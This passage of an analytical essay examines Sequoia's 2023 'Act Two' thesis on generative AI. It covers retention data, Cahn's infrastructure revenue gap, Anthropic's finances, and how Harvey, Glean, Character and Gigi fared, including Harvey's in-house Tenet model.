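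Aubakirova concluded that a model wins lasting customers if it is the first to solve a hard problem for them, because they then build their own products around it. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same research. He compared the models' retention, which ranged from the high single digits to about 40%, with roughly 90% for business software over five months and 80% for Facebook and Instagram. By his count, the best model keeps its lead for 41 days on average, and startups then move to the next one.

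Tunguz seems closer to the truth about loyalty to a single model, since even the best groups lost most of their members within half a year. But Sequoia worried about a different kind of loss. In these figures, a developer who moves from one Gemini model to the next counts as lost to the first, even though Google keeps the customer and the developer keeps using AI. OpenRouter is also designed to make switching easy, so its customers probably switch more than most.

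Ordinary users were much more settled, at least for a while. For most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider, according to Moore and Moore. Charles River Associates found that up to the end of that year, new assistants mostly enlarged the market rather than taking users from each other. That changed in 2026. Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps fell from 73% to 57% worldwide between August 2025 and February 2026. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that removals of the app jumped by about 295% in a day after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February, and many of those users appeared to move to Claude. So consumers can leave a leading assistant quickly when they have a reason, even if they use AI as much as before.

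### Cahn's $200 billion question

Huang and Grady connected retention to a larger worry about money by quoting their Sequoia colleague David Cahn, who had asked what people would use all the new AI infrastructure for. The calculation behind the question appears in David Cahn's *AI’s $200B Question* (2023):

1. Nvidia would soon be selling GPUs at a rate of about $50 billion a year.
2. Running a GPU in a data center costs about as much again, mostly for energy in this first version, which brings the total to $100 billion.
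3. The companies using the GPUs need a profit margin of 50%, so they must earn $200 billion from their customers over the chips' lifetime.

Cahn then assumed annual AI revenue of $10 billion each for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, $5 billion each for six other companies, and $1 billion for OpenAI. He called the $71 billion total extremely generous, but it still left a shortfall of more than $125 billion.

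The calculation compares revenue over a chip's whole life with revenue in one year. If chips last four years, those bought in the first year need to earn only $50 billion a year, less than Cahn's own $71 billion. The full $200 billion a year is needed only once four years' worth of chips are in use at the same time. His $200 billion is therefore a fair target for an industry that keeps buying at the same rate, but too high for the start of a boom.

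Guido Appenzeller, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, objected on other grounds. According to *a16z investor*, a summary by Ben's Bites, he argued that AI would become part of all software, so $50 billion of GPUs should be compared with the $5 trillion the world spends on information technology. That is a good reason to look beyond sales labeled "AI". But someone has to cover the cost of the GPUs, and it doesn't show that customers will pay more for software because it contains AI.

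In March 2024, Sequoia's Huang told founders that "the math isn't mathing yet". She said the industry had spent about $50 billion on Nvidia's chips in the previous year, while generative AI had brought in about $3 billion, excluding the extra AI revenue of the big technology and cloud companies.

Cahn has updated his number several times, to $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. In the 2024 essay, published by Sequoia Capital, he also answered people who compared GPUs to railroads, which eventually attracted traffic. He wrote that the owner of a rail line can often charge a high price because few other lines run along the same route, but anyone can rent out computing by the hour, and better chips soon make the old ones less valuable. Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, put the total since ChatGPT's launch at around $3 trillion. He also thought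 that his method would increasingly underestimate the requirement, because memory prices were soaring and the method ignores chips that Nvidia doesn't make.

### Anthropic's revenue and its bills

Cahn acknowledged that AI coding had created a clearer way to pay for the data centers, and singled out Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure is an annual rate of $68 billion, more than 20 times what Huang had counted for all generative AI startups in early 2024.

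Cahn multiplies Nvidia's data center sales by four, so his $1.5 trillion implies sales of about $375 billion a year. The $3 billion revenue figure from early 2024 was 6% of the $50 billion spent on chips, whereas Anthropic's revenue alone is now about 18% of the $375 billion. The gap has narrowed relative to spending but grown in dollars, from $47 billion to roughly $300 billion. Counting revenue from OpenAI and others would reduce the latter figure.

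Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from companies that have increased their use of its models. The research firm Sacra reports that about 11,900 large customers supplied 74% of revenue over the past year, while some 40 million smaller ones supplied the rest. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times what they had spent earlier. Those customers evidently found the models valuable, despite what the charts of phone app use might suggest.

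Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan reports that the company mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It also booked $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, it would have made a profit, but its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

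To get cheaper computing, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments outside that total. Data center owners can count on these sums as future income, but in Cahn's terms they don't fill the hole, because Anthropic must first collect the money from its own customers. At the third quarter's rate, covering the $895 billion would take about 13 years of revenue.

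## What Act Two companies were meant to be, and what they became

Huang and Grady thought AI companies could keep their users if founders started with a customer's problem. They called this Act Two approach "customer-back", and Act One's approach of starting with the new tool "technology-out". A technology-out founder might put a text box on top of GPT-4 and call it an AI lawyer. A customer-back founder might start with a law firm that has to check thousands of contracts before a merger, and would soon find that the firm also needs secure storage, links to the passages behind each answer, and a way for a senior lawyer to correct the result.

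The model would therefore be one part of an Act Two product. These products would often handle several media and would give people new ways to edit the output, such as Midjourney's commands for panning across a picture. Huang and Grady also redrew their market map. The 2022 version sorted companies by what their models produced, such as text or images, and the new one sorted them by how customers used their products.

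The distinction works better as advice to startups than as a theory of which companies succeed. ChatGPT succeeded even though it was almost entirely technology-out. OpenAI released it as a research preview and let the public work out what it was good for. But a startup that pays for access to the same model as everyone else can't expect to succeed that way.

### The shared playbook

Huang and Grady saw founders converging on the same methods for turning a demonstration into a dependable product. Model makers have since taken over several of these methods.

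| Method | How companies used it in 2023 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting for reasoning | Developers told the model to work in steps, compare approaches, or criticize a failed answer and retry | Model makers train models to do most of this unprompted |
| Fine-tuning | A company trained a model further on its own examples or on users' ratings | New general models overtook many of the results, but open-weight models have made it attractive again |
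| Retrieval | Software searched a company's documents and added relevant passages to the prompt | Still a separate part of most products |
| Agents | Software let the model use tools, check the result and choose its next step | Model makers train for this and also sell the surrounding software |

The change is clearest for reasoning. In the "tree-of-thought" method, a developer's program asked the model for several partial solutions, had it rate them, and pursued the best. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Sequoia's *Generative AI's Act o1*, published the following month, noted that o1 could backtrack when it got stuck and that such abilities were becoming "baked deeper into the models". By then, a startup whose main asset was a clever chain of prompts had lost most of its advantage.

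Retrieval lasted because a general model isn't trained on a customer's private files, and there are often too many for it to process at once. One of Harvey's tests, described below, uses contracts and other documents totaling up to 80 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Agents changed what companies could charge for. In 2023 Huang and Grady asked whether software could take a batch of customer support tickets and resolve them without help. A year later, Sequoia's example was Sierra, which charges for each problem its customer service agent resolves instead of selling a subscription for each employee. Sierra is probably the purest case of customer-back thinking in any of these essays, because it earns nothing when its software fails.

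### Four examples, three of them Sequoia's

Huang and Grady named four companies that were entering Act Two: Harvey, Glean, Character and Ava. They didn't mention in the text that Sequoia had already invested in three of them. Harvey (2023) announced that April that Sequoia had led the company's $21 million funding round. Sequoia's partner profile *Sonya Huang* dates the Glean investment to 2022.

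Huang and Grady's essay called Ava a digital companion. It is almost certainly the Ava that Endicott (2023), summarizing a report in The Times, described as a digital friend for young people, developed in Paris by Clara Gold and Etienne Genvrin with money from OpenAI and Sequoia. Another partner profile, Sequoia's *Jess Lee*, lists a 2023 seed investment in Gold's company under its present name, Gigi.

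The exception was Character, which had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz that March. Neither Sequoia profile lists it. So most of the evidence that the market was moving to Act Two came from companies Sequoia had invested in.

Gold launched **Ava** as a companion chatbot in 2023, turned the company into a dating app called Gigi in 2024, and later into a professional network, according to Global Dating Insights' *AI Dating App Gigi Pivots to LinkedIn Style Social Site*. Gold had found it frustrating to build a dating product that people would delete if it worked.

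**Character** kept its product, but in August 2024 its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google, which they had left to start the company. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in the deal, mainly for a license to Character's technology. Two months later Megan Garcia sued Character and Google, alleging that a chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families also sued. In November 2025, when it had about 20 million monthly users, Character stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended chats. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

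Users' attachment to Character made it look valuable, but it was also the source of the danger. In *Investing in Character.AI* (2023), Andreessen Horowitz partner Sarah Wang described her own chats as having grown from a novelty into something like a meaningful relationship. Huang and Grady treated long sessions as a sign of success. That is reasonable for most software, but session length is a poor guide to whether a companion is good for a lonely teenager. Character was also an odd example of Act Two, because the conversation with the model was nearly the whole product.

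**Glean** answers employees' questions by searching their company's documents, messages and other work software. It fits the definition much better, because most of the work is connecting to all those systems and showing each employee only what they are allowed to see. Investors valued it at $7.2 billion in June 2025, and that December it announced annual recurring revenue (a year's worth of current subscriptions) of $200 million.

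**Harvey**, which makes software for lawyers, has grown larger still. In September, Ambrogi (2026) reported in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* that the company had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue with more than 3,000 customers, or roughly $130,000 per customer. Harvey (2026) reported that 80% of the 100 top-ranked American law firms use its product, though a firm counts however few of its lawyers use it. The $15.5 billion valuation is almost 40 times revenue, so investors are paying mainly for future growth.

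### Harvey drops its model and builds another

Huang and Grady chose Harvey because it was "building custom LLMs for elite law firms". (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind ChatGPT.) OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 on American case law for Harvey, and reported in 2024 that lawyers preferred the custom model's answers to standard GPT-4's 97% of the time.

That advantage lasted about a year. By mid-2025, general reasoning models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were beating Harvey's custom model on BigLaw Bench, the company's own test, according to Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat*. Harvey dropped its model and sent each task to whichever outside model suited it. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* describes its product after that as a system for legal work, with ready-made workflows, connections to firms' documents and a tool for building agents.

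Harvey's case is close to a natural experiment on the 2023 claim about moats. The company kept growing after it lost its technical lead, so customers evidently weren't paying for the custom model. Sacra's two profiles put its annual recurring revenue at $150 million and $195 million, and that revenue has more than doubled since.

In 2026 Harvey went back to training models, and on August 20 it introduced Tenet, a version of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra explained the timing in a talk at a Sequoia event (Pereyra, in *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*). He said earlier post-training hadn't been worth the effort because the next general model soon matched the gains. Now, he said, the best open-weight models were strong enough that further training could bring them level with the leading closed models on a particular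 task.

Harvey couldn't use its clients' files for this. They are confidential and often legally privileged, and Pereyra said that the company couldn't put them even into its own models. Finished agreements are sometimes public, but the thousands of documents behind them almost never are. So Harvey's lawyers worked backwards:

1. They wrote a scenario and a list of problems for a model to find, such as a missing contract or two contracts that contradict each other.
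2. They used AI to generate a set of documents containing those problems, and outside data companies helped make the documents realistic.
3. They asked the model being trained for a memo on the risks and checked how many of the planted problems it had found.

Harvey and the AI infrastructure company Fireworks trained Tenet on about 1,750 tasks. The model tried each task several times, and another model graded every attempt against a checklist averaging 50 items. Training then made the better attempts more likely. The work took about 150 Nvidia chips and two months. Even at $10 per chip per hour, the computing would cost about $2 million, which Harvey can easily afford.

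The results are promising but smaller than they first sound. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, work passes only if it meets every item on the task's checklist. Tenet passed almost twice as many unseen tasks as the original Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points, which implies that it passes roughly one in five. On a related test of contract work, the company reports 20% more passes and the best score of any model. That gain is two percentage points on 50 tasks, or about one extra task.

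Training for narrower jobs worked better. For extracting facts from large batches of documents, a specialized model beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 points on citations, at about a tenth of the cost. On very large merger reviews, no standard model or coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Dividing the documents among sub-agents in a new way raised the score to 46.1%, and training the model to delegate properly raised it to 60.1%.

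Harvey calls Tenet, its first in-house model, a research preview, and Pereyra described the goal as a model to offer alongside the closed ones. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* therefore overstated the change when it reported that Harvey had "stopped renting" the thing its business depends on. Pereyra also acknowledged that the invented tasks don't match what customers do all day. A model that gets better at reviewing a merger may get no better at drafting an email, and Harvey can't look at clients' data to measure the gap.

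### Model makers and app makers converge

In 2023 Huang and Grady still expected model companies to focus on research and leave products to others. Sequoia explained why in October 2024, arguing that great researchers don't want to learn the details of every job in every industry, so it is "economically rational for them to stop at the API", the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. As evidence, it wrote that models had "largely failed" to become breakout products, with the notable exception of ChatGPT.

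That was a very large exception, since ChatGPT was the most popular AI product in the world. A model maker could also become a threat by learning one big industry, though the argument assumed it would have to learn many. Programming was the obvious candidate, because AI researchers write code themselves and know what they want from a tool.

Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that programs from a terminal window, in February 2025, four months after the essay. At Sequoia's conference that May, Huang said coding had reached "screaming product-market fit". Anthropic, a model maker, was taking a large part of that market. Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by November and more than $2.5 billion a year by the following February.

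Cursor, an AI code editor from the startup Anysphere, moved the other way. It grew by giving programmers access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and it also reached annualized revenue of $1 billion in November 2025. But Anthropic was by then both a major supplier and a direct competitor, so it could undercut Cursor on price. If a month of heavy use costs Anthropic $100 in computing and it charges Cursor $200 for the same use, Anthropic can sell a $150 subscription at a profit, while Cursor would lose $50 by matching the price. Cursor introduced its own coding model, Composer, in October 2025, and built the second version on an open-weight Kimi model. Pereyra named Composer as the inspiration for Harvey's effort.

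By 2026 Sequoia was writing in *Own Your Intelligence*, its guide for founders, that the app and intelligence layers "are starting to merge", with labs moving up into products and app companies moving down into training. This is nearly the reverse of the separation it had forecast. Character is the main exception. It began by building its own models but relied more on other companies' models after the Google deal, when it had just lost its founders and part of its research team.

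The merger is still partial. In *Own Your Intelligence*, the opening talk at the event behind the guide, Huang said companies mostly still rent models for coding agents because they want the strongest performance available. For autocomplete, which suggests the next few words of code as a programmer types, most now run models they control. Those requests are so frequent that speed and cost matter more than top performance.

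Sequoia invested in model companies as well as apps, although in its 2024 essay it called apps the most interesting layer for venture capital and warned that investors in model companies tended to be "wowed by science". It had owned part of OpenAI since 2021, and it invested in Anthropic in 2026.

There is still a good case for independent app companies. Pereyra argued that the labs' general agents help one person at a time, while a law firm might have 10,000 clients and put 20 to 30 people on a single matter for six months. Somebody has to coordinate those people and their agents, deal with outside parties and keep the project profitable. Harvey also operates in 60 countries, where customers prefer different models, and it needs a substitute whenever one provider fails. Labs have little incentive to sell their rivals' models, so a law firm that wants a choice of models has a reason to buy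 from an independent company.

Labs can enter these markets too, though. Anthropic released a legal plugin for its Cowork agent at the end of January 2026, and shares in the legal publishers Thomson Reuters and RELX fell sharply in early February. Harvey's revenue has kept rising since then, so the plugin hasn't replaced it, but law firms buy slowly, and a few months of growth can't show whether it eventually will.

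### Customers, data and learning loops

When they graded the 2022 essay, Huang and Grady had concluded that "the moats are in the customers, not the data". They thought workflows and user networks would protect a company for longer than anything its model had learned, though they made an exception for very specialized data.

Grady repeated the first half in April 2026. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) summed up its advice to founders as "get MAD", short for moats, affordance and the diffusion gap. *Sequoia's 'This is AGI' talk, distilled*, a developer's summary by Hunter G, explains the terms. The moat is a close fit with the customer, which outlasts any feature because capabilities change faster than customers do. Affordance means that it is obvious how to use a product, and Claude Code had almost none for an ordinary office worker because it ran in a terminal window. The diffusion gap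 is the difference between what models can do and what large companies have put to use.

Later that year, Sequoia returned to proprietary data, listing it among the reasons to own a model. It also recommended recording what an agent did on each task and what the user then changed or undid, so that the system improves with use. This is recognizably the data flywheel of 2022. Huang warned that a single dominant AI would absorb everyone else's data flywheels, and told founders "not your weights, not your product".

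Sequoia explains the change by saying that each new frontier release could once make months of work training an open model obsolete, whereas companies can now start close to the frontier. This answers only part of the objection, because a better starting point makes the first version more useful but doesn't stop the next general model from overtaking it.

Harvey's benchmark shows how large that risk is. Moonshot's Kimi site reports that in a test by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, Kimi K2.6 passed none of the tasks and its successor, K3, passed 26.7%. The setup differed from Harvey's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but one new generation of a general model gained far more than the nine points Harvey got from its own training. Harvey can carry its tasks and grading checklists over to the next model, which makes them a more durable asset than Tenet.

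Even that asset isn't a conventional data moat. Harvey has published some of its datasets, and it shares data with the labs to help them improve their models. Pereyra expects the most valuable data to be the private files that law firms use to train their own systems with Harvey's help. The firms would own that data, and Harvey would profit because they trust it with the work. That is much closer to the 2023 idea that the moat is in the customers than to a flywheel that pools everyone's data.

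Sequoia's new advice also suits its portfolio. Sequoia has invested in Fireworks and LangChain, which both taught sessions at the event and sell tools for companies that want to build their own AI. Huang's profile calls Fireworks the leading "own your intelligence" platform. But Huang also told founders not to abandon the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Sequoia owns shares in those companies too.
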